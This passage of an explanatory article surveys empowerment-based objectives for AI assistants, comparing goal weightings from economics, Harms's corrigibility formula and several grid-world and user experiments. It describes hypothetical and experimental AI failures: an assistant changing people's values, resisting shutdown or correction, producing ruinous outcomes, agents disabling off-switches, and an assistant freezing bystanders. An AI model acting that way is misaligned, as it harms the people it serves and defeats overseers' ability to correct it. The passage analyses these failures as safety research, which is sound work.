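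In the hallway, the assistant might start with a weight of 0.2 on each goal and open Door A. Then it sees the person glance at a clinic leaflet, which it considers four times as likely if they want treatment as if they have any other goal. The weight on treatment rises to 0.5 and each of the others falls to 0.125, so Door B now scores 0.625 and Door A 0.375.

Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the assistant learns and how fast it unlearns, since people change their minds. If the weights move halfway back to equal each day, Door B still leads by 0.51 to 0.49 after one day without new evidence. After two days, the assistant would open Door A again. An assistant that unlearns very quickly is close to one that only empowers, and one that never unlearns is close to the assistant in an assistance game. The designer still chooses the weights to which the assistant returns.

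## Equal, reasonable, inferred or simple goals

Economists faced the same choice of weights when they tried to measure freedom. Conventional welfare economics judges a set of options by the one the person picks. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On the conventional view, she is equally well off whether that is the only career open to her or one of many. Economists who disagree have to say what the other careers are worth, and their answers depend on whose preferences they count.

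### Counting every option equally

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) start from three axioms about when one set of options offers more freedom than another:

- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, does not change which set offers more freedom.
- **Monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Anonymity.** All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.

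They prove that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it counts the options. In the hallway, for example, anonymity means that a red mural alone offers as much freedom as treatment alone. Adding the blue mural to each means that red and blue together equal treatment and blue. By the same reasoning, treatment and blue equal treatment and home. Red and blue therefore tie with everything behind Door B. Door A ranks higher because it also has the green mural.

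Foster relaxes the axioms to see which one produces this result. If the axioms require only that a second option never reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, which treats all sets as equal. If independence also applies only to adding options, the count may stop at some number, so that a fifth option, for example, adds no freedom. All of these rankings still treat the options alike because of the anonymity axiom, which has the same effect as Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom.

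Anonymity is plausible if freedom means having a choice. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) describe a society that forces people into different lives regardless of their preferences, so there is a lot of variety but nobody has any choice. Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. Three options that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal" would offer as much freedom as three that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful".

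Foster thinks counting options makes sense when nothing distinguishes them, but anyone who knows something about people's preferences must justify ignoring it. A designer usually knows something, for example that most people in pain would rather see a doctor than have a green wall.

Counting options also assumes that the person chooses among them. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy chose instead, extra options could only do harm. If the choice were random, adding any option worse than the average would do harm. This second case partly applies to people who often choose by mistake.

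### Preferences a reasonable person might hold

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed a more selective rule, which counts only the preferences that a reasonable person might hold. Foster's *effective freedom* shows how such a rule could rank sets of options. The designer lists the preferences that count, without needing to weight them. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option.

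This can work even when the preferences conflict completely. In Foster's example, Kamala judges films by their dance scenes and fight scenes. On some nights she wants dancing and no fighting, and on others the reverse, so her two preferences rank four films in opposite orders. Together, the most dance-heavy and most fight-heavy films offer her more freedom than the two in between, because they include her favourite on either kind of night.

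In the hallway example, the rule solves the problem with colours. If every reasonable person is indifferent between two shades of blue, adding the second shade behind Door A adds no freedom. But the rule does not rank Doors A and B if one reasonable person most wants a mural and another most wants treatment. The designer could decide that no reasonable person would rank a mural above treatment, and Door B would then rank higher. However, some people do put off an operation to finish a painting, and the designer would have to call them unreasonable.

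There are two ways to give every door the score a maximizer needs. The first, Foster's, counts every option, available or not, for which a set contains something at least as good under each preference on the list. Suppose one preference ranks the three murals equal first, and the only other ranks treatment first, home second and the murals equal last. Door A then scores 3 and Door B scores 2. If the designer merges the murals into one option, Door A scores 1 and Door B still scores 2. The score therefore depends again on the number of colours, although neither preference distinguishes between them. According to *Notes on Effective Freedom*, a companion paper, this approach can reproduce either Pattanaik and Xu's count or the conventional view, depending on which preferences are on the list.

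The other method, which Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995, gives each preference a probability and a utility function, then averages the utility of the best available option. For a choice with only one step, this is essentially Turner and colleagues' POWER. Suppose every ordering of the five outcomes is equally likely, and an outcome's utility is one plus the number of outcomes it beats. The best of Door A's three outcomes averages 4.5, and the best of Door B's two averages 4. Dividing by 6 gives 3/4 and 2/3, the same POWER values the doors had with random rewards. Weighting all possible preferences equally is therefore another way of counting options.

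### Tastes that people reveal

In 1979, David Kreps suggested a way to learn from people which of their preferences matter. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain it with a diner who must choose a menu now for a dinner several months away. If the diner knew what they would feel like eating, they would value a menu with soup and fish no more than a menu with only the dish they preferred. A diner who prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone must think they might want either one.

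Kreps proved that, under mild conditions, a person who values flexibility chooses as if they used this formula:

value of a menu = Σ over possible tastes s of [ utility of the best dish on the menu under s ]

This has the same form as an average over goals, but the weights come from the person's own choices. The person does not need to list their future tastes, and may want to keep an option open without being able to say what for.

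Different sets of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues consider a diner who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. The tastes in either half of this table explain that preference.

| Possible taste | Soup | Fish | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First explanation, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First explanation, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second explanation, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
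| Second explanation, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second explanation, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Longer menus are worth more under both, so nobody can tell from the diner's choices between these menus whether the diner has a second favourite.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by allowing menus to include lotteries. Suppose the menu offers soup or a coin toss between fish and pie, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between soup and fish. Under the first explanation, the new item never beats the existing ones, and the menu is still worth 5. Under the second, it is the best choice for someone with taste 2, and the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. Whether the diner prefers the larger menu therefore shows which explanation is right. More generally, such choices identify the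 set of possible tastes if each taste values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Some axioms in the 2001 paper were too weak for two of its three kinds of formula, and a correction by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) supplied stronger ones.

Even these choices do not reveal how likely each taste is. Suppose someone's choices show that access to treatment is worth 0.9 to them. They might have a 10% chance of wanting treatment and value it at 9 when they do, or a 90% chance of wanting it and value it at 1. The product of probability and value is the same in both cases, and an assistant needs only that product to rank the doors as this person would. But if the designer gives every goal a reward of 1, as in the three-door example, the weight on treatment could be 0.1 or 0.9.

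Money can distinguish the two cases if its value to the person doesn't depend on what their taste turns out to be. Suppose the person can take a payment worth 5 instead of treatment. In the first case, adding treatment to the menu raises the menu's value from 5 to 5.4, because the person would choose treatment one time in ten. In the second case, they would always take the money, so treatment adds nothing.

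Economists have found other ways to identify the probabilities. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine people's choice of menu with what they later pick from it. If people correctly anticipate their own choices, these data identify the probabilities and the strength of each taste. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses menus that depend on observable events. Under a further condition, choices between these menus identify how likely each taste is, given the event.

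Inferred weights have one clear advantage over counting, which is that they can be negative. Dekel and colleagues give a taste a negative weight to represent someone who wants cake off the menu because they expect to be tempted by it. POWER cannot represent this wish because it never falls when a person gains an option.

However, the method assumes that people's choices of menu reflect their preferences. An observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether someone picked a short menu to avoid temptation or out of habit, which is the problem Mindermann and Armstrong identified. The method also covers only the options that someone has put on a menu. Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that people know all the actions they could take.

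### Whether a person's actions matter

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different kind of measure in 2024. Harms wanted to define *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. For this it matters whether people get what they want because of what they do. Harms therefore compares how things turn out when someone acts on their own values with how they turn out when the same person acts on random ones:

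power = E[ v(outcome when the person acts on v) ] − E[ v(outcome when the person acts on v′) ]

Here v and v′ are value functions, which assign a number to every outcome, and each is drawn separately at random from a distribution Q. Both terms use v to judge the outcome, and in both, everything about the person other than their deliberate actions (their body language, for example) reflects v′.

In Harms's example, a queen named Alice orders dinner from her servants. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5%. Under Q, each food's value is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100.

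Suppose the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. She gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The average value of her dinner is 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, each food would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her power is the difference between the two averages, about 31.

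The table adds three other sets of servants. The third row is not in Harms's example.

| What the servants do | Average value when the queen acts on her own values | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always bring the order | 70 | 56.7 |
| Always bring one of the two foods she did not order | −15 | −28.3 |
| Ignore the order and read her body language | 13.3 | 0 |

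In the last row, the real queen gets pizza every night, but the measure still assigns her no power because her dinner would be the same whatever she ordered. A measure based only on which foods she would get if she wanted them would give these servants the highest score. The third row shows that channel capacity does not change when someone swaps two buttons, whereas Harms's measure falls when actions stop producing the results that people want from them.

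### The incentive to change what someone wants

The measure needs a distribution Q, and Harms gives two reasons not to use the assistant's best estimate of what the person values. If the assistant is certain of the person's values, v′ always equals v, so the two terms are equal and the person's measured power is zero, however well the assistant serves them. If the assistant is uncertain, it can raise the score by making the person's values less predictable.

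Suppose someone wants pizza on a fraction p of nights and cake on the rest, values the one they want at 1 and the other at 0, and always gets what they order. The first term is 1. The second is the chance that two randomly drawn goals match, p² + (1 − p)², so the person's power is 2p(1 − p). For someone who wants pizza nine nights in ten, that is 0.18. If the assistant changes their tastes so that they want cake half the time, their power rises to 0.5, even though they got what they wanted every night before the change too. Effective empowerment rewards unpredictability in the same way.

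Harms therefore fixes Q in advance. The assistant then gains nothing from randomizing someone's values but could still gain from changing them, as Byrnes feared with Cannell's proposal. To discourage this, Harms multiplies the increase in power by a measure of how close people's values stay to what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. One such measure is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of values, in nats.

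For the person in the pizza example, moving from nine nights in ten to an even split gives D = 0.51 and a similarity of 0.6. The assistant therefore still changes this person's values if doing so raises the gain in power by more than two thirds.

The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome. An assistant that discusses the history of philosophy with someone might change their values, and Harms accepts that the formula wrongly discourages this. One commenter pointed out that the formula could also stop the assistant from protecting people against manipulation by others, even if they asked for protection. Harms also noted that, over longer periods, a person without the assistant's help might build another AI system that changes their values. The assistant would then have a reason to make the same changes itself.

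### Simple goals and the choice of language

There are infinitely many possible value functions, so Q cannot give them all equal weight. Harms gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. This partly solves the problem of colours, because a value function that treats all shades of blue alike has a shorter description than one that ranks them. Extra shades would then add little to a person's power. Harms calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and requires only that the assistant cannot change it.

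The length of a description depends on the programming language or, in theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how much this choice matters. It matters little for predicting a sequence by giving simpler explanations more weight, because switching languages changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant, and the evidence eventually outweighs the initial weights.

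They find no such protection for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct a language that makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose, in three steps:

1. The language gives half of the total weight to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it.
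2. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects an average reward above some small threshold ε.
3. While the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts exactly what the ordinary ones do, so experience never lowers its weight.

The rigged language can be similar to an ordinary one. With ε at 0.001, translating a program from the ordinary language into the rigged one adds only about ten bits. The choice of language also affects intelligence tests of this kind. A policy of doing nothing scores close to the top in some languages, and AIXI scores close to the bottom in others.

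These theorems concern weights on environments, but Harms's weights on value functions depend on the choice of language in a similar way. Suppose a language describes "wants a mural" in 10 bits and "wants treatment" in 11. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an assistant that averages over these two goals gives murals a weight of 2/3 and opens Door A. If the language instead describes "wants treatment" in 9 bits, murals get a weight of 1/3 and the assistant opens Door B. In prediction, evidence would eventually correct a two-bit difference, but here the difference remains because Harms's Q never changes.

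For the same reason, a fixed goal distribution Q cannot reflect what people will probably want later. Harms considered a version of the objective that averages power over time and found that the assistant might refuse to use up resources, because the person could later turn out to want anything. It might also resist shutting down when told to, because that would leave the person with less help later.

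Nobody has found a language that is clearly the right one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He let universal machines simulate one another at random and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. A designer could require that programs have short translations to and from a reference language, but would then have to choose the reference language.

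Simplicity is also a poor guide to what people want. If someone's actual values take 100 more bits to describe than a simple wish, those values get 2^100 times less weight. This is harmless when the assistant can carry out any order, but when it has to prepare for some requests at the expense of others, it will prepare for the simple ones.

### A reward for ruining the world

In 2024, Harms described one feature of the formula as "somewhat worrying". The assistant could raise the score by making each outcome bad according to the value functions that did not ask for it. About a year later, while working through a toy problem, Harms realized that this was a serious flaw. The argument assumes that the assistant is very capable and can tell what someone values without relying on what they say:

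1. In the first term of the formula, the person acts on v while their body language shows v′. The two usually differ.
2. In the second term, the person acts on v′ and their body language also shows v′, so they always match.
3. When action and body language differ, the assistant raises the score by doing what the person asked.
4. When they match, the subtracted term dominates. The assistant raises the score by producing an outcome that is as bad as possible according to the most heavily weighted value functions.
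5. Real people usually ask for what they value, so in practice the assistant nearly always sees a match.

The assistant would therefore obey in the hypothetical cases that earn it a high score, but do harm in real ones. Harms suggests that the easiest way to do this would be to stop accepting correction and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

A dinner with five dishes shows the size of the incentive. Suppose there are four equally likely value functions. Each gives 100 to its own favourite out of pizza, cake, broccoli and soup, 0 to the other three, and −100 to gruel. People always order their favourite. If the assistant always brings the order, the first term is 100 and the second is 25, so power is 75. If it instead brings the order when order and body language differ, and gruel when they match, the first term falls to 50, because a quarter of the random draws match.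 The second term falls to −100, because everyone who orders what they want gets gruel. Power doubles to 150.

Harms's original dinner example does not have this problem because the average value of every food under its Q is zero. In the gruel example, the averages would also be zero if every value function had a mirror image with the opposite numbers and the same weight, and the assistant would then bring what people ordered. But if the programming language needs one extra bit to reverse the signs, the mirror images have half the weight of the originals, and the assistant serves gruel again.

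### Attempts to repair the formula

Harms considered two repairs. The simpler one is to remove the subtracted term. The result is close to POWER with an imperfect planner. The assistant no longer gains from ruining anything, but the weights matter more when an order is unclear. If someone mumbles a word that could be "soup" or "cake", the assistant brings whichever has more weight under Q. Harms worries that gathering power might be useful under most value functions, so an assistant with ambiguous instructions could gather power until the person gave clearer ones.

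The other repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third random draw, v*. In the second term, the person still acts on v′, but their body language shows v*. Their actions and body language no longer match in that term, so the assistant cannot use a match to tell the two terms apart. In the dinner example, when someone orders pizza, bringing pizza now scores 75 and bringing gruel scores 0, so the assistant brings pizza.

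But the assistant can still raise its score by producing outcomes that other value functions rate badly. Suppose it could make a pizza that the person who ordered it values at 90, but that comes with something the other three value functions rate at −100. The average over all four is −52.5, so this pizza scores 90 − (−52.5) = 142.5, far more than the ordinary one. Harms did not work through a case like this, but objected that the repair kept the minus sign and made the formula more complicated without clearly capturing what power means. Under the repair, the assistant also plans as if people's values affected it only through their deliberate actions. If their values affect it in other ways, nobody can be sure what it will do.

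Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a warning, and now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim. In 2024, Harms had already argued that training an AI system on carefully chosen examples would be safer than training it on any such formula. A commenter asked how anyone would choose the examples when people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Harms proposed starting with cautious, uncontroversial examples from a small set of familiar tasks and training the system to remain passive everywhere else.

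## Experiments with empowering assistants

No known experiment varies only the goal distribution of an empowerment objective. Researchers have instead compared empowering assistants with assistants that infer goals or act at random. These comparisons still provide some evidence, because each one fixes both what people want and which outcomes the assistant's empowerment measure counts. If the two match closely, a good result is unsurprising, and a designer can't infer from it how the assistant would treat people who want something else.

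### Clearing a path

In the oldest of these comparisons, from 2020, Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person between blocks on a grid. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped at the centre |
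|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference did best with a short list of candidate goals that included the true one. When the list contained every cell, and so always included the true goal, success at the centre fell to 50%. An assistant that was still unsure of the goal could push a block onto it, as an assistant with the wrong list did. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would free the person, and they suggest combining the two methods.

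The empowerment method used no list of goals, but it needed a definition of an outcome. It sampled 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final states of the person and the blocks. Two outcomes that differed only in the position of a block therefore counted separately. Du and colleagues did not report a version that counted only the person's position.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the grid harder by raising the number of blocks from two to five, seven and ten. Their assistant maximized effective empowerment, estimated with a neural network. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually earned as much reward. With more blocks, it earned significantly more, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. Goal inference and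 reward inference also failed on all but the easiest grid. A version of the new assistant that considered only the next step did far worse than one that planned ahead.

In a small experiment for their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham placed a locked door between a simulated person and the cell the person wanted to reach. Only the robot could open the door. The robot's list of possible goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. They presented this as a proof of concept and did not compare their method with another or try a different list of goals.

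Different weights on the cells could hardly have changed that result. Opening the door gives the person access to more cells and, once the robot has moved aside, takes none away. It therefore raises the score as long as the cells beyond the door have some weight, just as Door C beats doing nothing in the three-door example. But if the list had contained only cells on the person's side, the robot would have had no reason to fetch the key.

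Du and colleagues' grid favours empowerment in a similar way. Each simulated person's goal was a random cell, so an assistant that counted reachable states was preparing for roughly the goals these people would have. A harder test would be a grid in which most people wanted one particular cell and clearing the way to it blocked several others.

### Goals that use up options

Reaching a cell on these grids doesn't limit which goals the person can reach later, but landing a spacecraft does, because the craft stays where it lands. Du and colleagues' study with real people used the video game *Lunar Lander*, in which a pilot fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. An automatic copilot could override the pilot's commands. It had access to the pilot's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags.

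The copilot's training reward already included a term for landing at the right place. Du and colleagues added a bonus for the person's ability to control the craft, which they estimated by simulating ten random flights from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. They tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 for this bonus with simulated pilots and kept 0.001 because it performed best.

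With that coefficient, a simulated pilot who chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for a copilot trained without the bonus. For a pilot who tended to repeat the previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.4%). Twenty people then flew 50 episodes with each copilot, and on average they succeeded 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also reported that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier and gave them more control over the craft, but the difference in control was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

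Some participants said the helpful copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. When the empowerment coefficient was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The study therefore supports adding a small empowerment bonus to a reward for the right goal, but not replacing that reward with empowerment. The coefficient also contains information about goals, because Du and colleagues chose it based on how well pilots did at a task the researchers already knew.

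The lander is the only one of these tasks in which success reduces a person's options, and it is also the one in which too much empowerment prevented success, with the copilot hovering instead of landing. Myers and colleagues' worry about families who want a child is similar, since having a child can also reduce a person's options.

### Learning what counts from behaviour

Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner, a simulated cook, had learned by copying recorded play and always aimed to make and serve food. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

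| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In Cramped Room, the empowering assistant scored 91.33 and reward inference scored 39.24, but the random assistant scored 69.26. In the other two kitchens, the random assistant did about as well as reward inference. Reward inference had evidently failed to learn much about what the cook wanted, so the table is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general. The empowering assistant's advantage over the random assistant is more informative, and it appears in every kitchen.

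With the same kitchen and simulated cook, changing from Du and colleagues' measure to effective empowerment raised the reward from about 5 to 91. Du and colleagues' measure rewards variety in the outcomes of random behaviour, while effective empowerment gives weight to what the cook is trying to do. This difference may explain some of the gain, but the two methods also estimate their quantities in different ways, and Myers and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to its difficulty with complex environments.

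In Coordination Ring, effective empowerment led the assistant to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead made the cook's actions more influential, but someone who wanted soup quickly might have preferred help with the fuller pot. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated cook.

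A later experiment did involve real people. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to suggest code while a programmer types. Their idea is that an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The method has four steps:

1. Take a program from a dataset and cut it off at a random point.
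2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that actually came next, first for a short continuation and then for longer ones.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold, written 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

For example, with η = 0.32 the threshold is about 0.8. Suppose the next few words have a probability of 0.9, and the words after them have a probability of 0.5 given the first few. The first few words pass the threshold, but the full sequence has a probability of 0.45, so the assistant learns to stop after the first few words.

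This relates to effective empowerment because someone's choice of words cannot carry more information about the future than the choice itself contains. Predictable text contains little information, so writing it gives a programmer little influence, and they lose little if the assistant writes it for them. This reasoning does not measure how much influence the programmer has afterwards. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation.

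The first test used 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative training or prompting method. The gain was smaller in some other pairings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 21.8%, compared with 19.8% for the best alternative, a difference about the size of the standard error.

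In the user study, 18 programmers each worked on one of two problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Each person tried the empowering assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. They preferred the empowering assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were shorter, so some people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less.

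The goal distribution is implicit in the language model that estimates the probabilities. Ellis and colleagues did not give this model the problem that the programmer was solving. Its estimate therefore averages over everything a programmer who had typed the same code might be writing, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each continuation. If nine programmers in ten would finish a line the same way, the assistant offers that ending to the tenth as well. The tenth programmer can reject it in a moment, so the wrong weights do little harm in code completion.

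Granularity matters here too, because a trivial choice can contain as much information as an important one. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", the name contains log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A choice among three equally likely algorithms contains the same amount, although it may decide whether the program works. With η = 0.32, the assistant stops before either choice. In the study with people, Ellis and colleagues used η = 4, which participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer. The assistant could then complete text with a probability as low as 1/16, so it could make either choice for the programmer.

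Ellis and colleagues estimated the probabilities with different language models, but for each assistant they used its own untrained version. Because the goal distribution changed along with the assistant, we can't tell from the results which of the two mattered. In both this study and the lander study, the experimenters gave every participant a task, so neither study measured how well an assistant serves people who choose their own goals.

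### People outside the objective

An assistant that empowers one person gives no weight to anyone else's goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, measured how this affects a bystander. Its experiments used 400 small generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Each time the user or the bystander reached their goal cell, they received a reward of 1 and a new goal at a random open position.

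The assistant maximized either the user's effective empowerment or progress towards the user's goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, although their appendix describes an assistant that can see the goal. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value when the assistant acted at random. For each type of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 grids in which the bystander was worse off.

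| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of these percentages are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as any loss relative to the random assistant. If they applied no threshold, an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could count as harmful in about half the grids by chance. The 96% is well above that level. Judging by the 27%, the empowering assistant usually left the bystander better off than the random one did, but the random assistant is a weak baseline because it could freeze the bystander too.

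The harm varied by grid. In one, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and then blocked it. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

A broader goal set can reduce a bystander's loss, as the case of the trapped bystander shows. Neither assistant's objective gave the bystander any weight. The assistant that pursued the user's goal had no reason to clear the corner. The empowering assistant counted the corner among the places the user might go, and the bystander lost less.

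The two assistants differed in their goal distributions, with one putting all its weight on one goal and the other spreading it over many cells, but they also treated the bystander differently. The differences in the table may therefore not all be due to the goal distribution. The calculation of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the empowering assistant expected those movements. Yang and colleagues think the other assistant treated them as interference, and that freezing the bystander removed it. An assistant with many goals but no assumption of random movement might also learn to freeze people.

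Yang and colleagues then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights, on 110 more grids. In 106 of these, an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective significantly raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer to how much weight each person should have, so the designer has to choose how to weight people as well as goals.

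### Randomizing the goals

The closest thing to a direct test comes from attainable utility preservation, the method that penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent one main task and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) | / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

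R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and "nothing" means waiting for one step. If an action lowers one goal's value from 10 to 6 and another's from 10 to 9, the total change is 5 out of 20. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17, in reward.

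Turner and colleagues tested this on five small grids, each with a tempting side effect. In one, taking the shortest route to the goal could push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In another, the agent could finish its task only by disabling its off-switch. The agent never saw a penalty for these side effects.

In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 goals by default, but when they varied the number, five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effects, even though none of the goals described them. They conclude that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. For instance, a crate stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach, which interferes with most random goals.

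Other parts of the design mattered more in these grids. A version that planned ahead passed all five tests with random goals. A version that compared acting with waiting for only one step disabled its off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.996. If the agent could still disable the switch one step later, disabling it now changes the value by only 1. The change is 250 when the comparison is with being shut down. A version that penalized only losses of ability also disabled the switch, since avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's abilities.

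An earlier method, relative reachability, allows a partial comparison of two sets of goals. Its auxiliary goals are, in effect, to reach each individual state, instead of random rewards over all states. It failed two of the five tests, but it also measured change from a different starting point and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues did not test it with their own choices on those two points, but they expect it would then pass all five tests, which would mean that the goals did not cause the failures.

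The success of random goals is encouraging, but redrawing them tests only whether the agent depends on a lucky sample. Every draw came from the same distribution, which gives each state an independent reward. Under this distribution, Door A beats Door B because the model treats each colour of mural as a separate state. More draws would make that preference more consistent but would not show whether it is a good one. The method is also designed to leave abilities as they are, so it seldom involves choosing which ability to increase at the expense of another.

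Random goals can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the main goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction was then 1 regardless of the auxiliary goals, and the agent's reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished, like the copilot that would not land.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die and a small disturbance can spread. Learning to pursue uniformly random goals in this game would have required far too much experience, so the agent had a single auxiliary goal. The goal came from a neural network that had learned, during random exploration, to compress what the agent saw into one number. The environment and the learning method changed along with the auxiliary goal. All of these experiments concerned the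 agent's own abilities, not those of a person it was helping.

### The missing comparison

Findings about one measure may not hold for another. In simulations of random one-step situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the best state was the same under capacity, goal revelation and individual power only about half the time. They mention a companion manuscript on what an assistant would do if it maximized each measure.

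A small experiment could test the effect of the goal distribution directly. Suppose a simulated person stands between two rooms, and the assistant must leave a block in one of the two doorways. The left room has nine cells and the right room has four. If every cell is a goal with equal weight, the assistant clears the left doorway. If each room counts as one goal, the doorways tie. If each cell on the right has three times the weight of a cell on the left, the right room totals 12 and the left room 9, so the assistant clears the right doorway. An experimenter could train the same assistant under each goal distribution, keep the grid and the person's behaviour fixed, and record how often people who want each room get in.

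## Sampling from good actions instead of taking the best

An assistant that always takes the best action can switch from one door to another when the goal distribution changes only slightly. A designer who doesn't trust the weights on the goals could have the assistant follow the score less closely by choosing at random among several good actions.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The rule needs a base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. A *quantilizer* then works as follows:

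1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Go down the ranking until the base chances of the actions add up to a chosen fraction q, and count only part of the last action if necessary.
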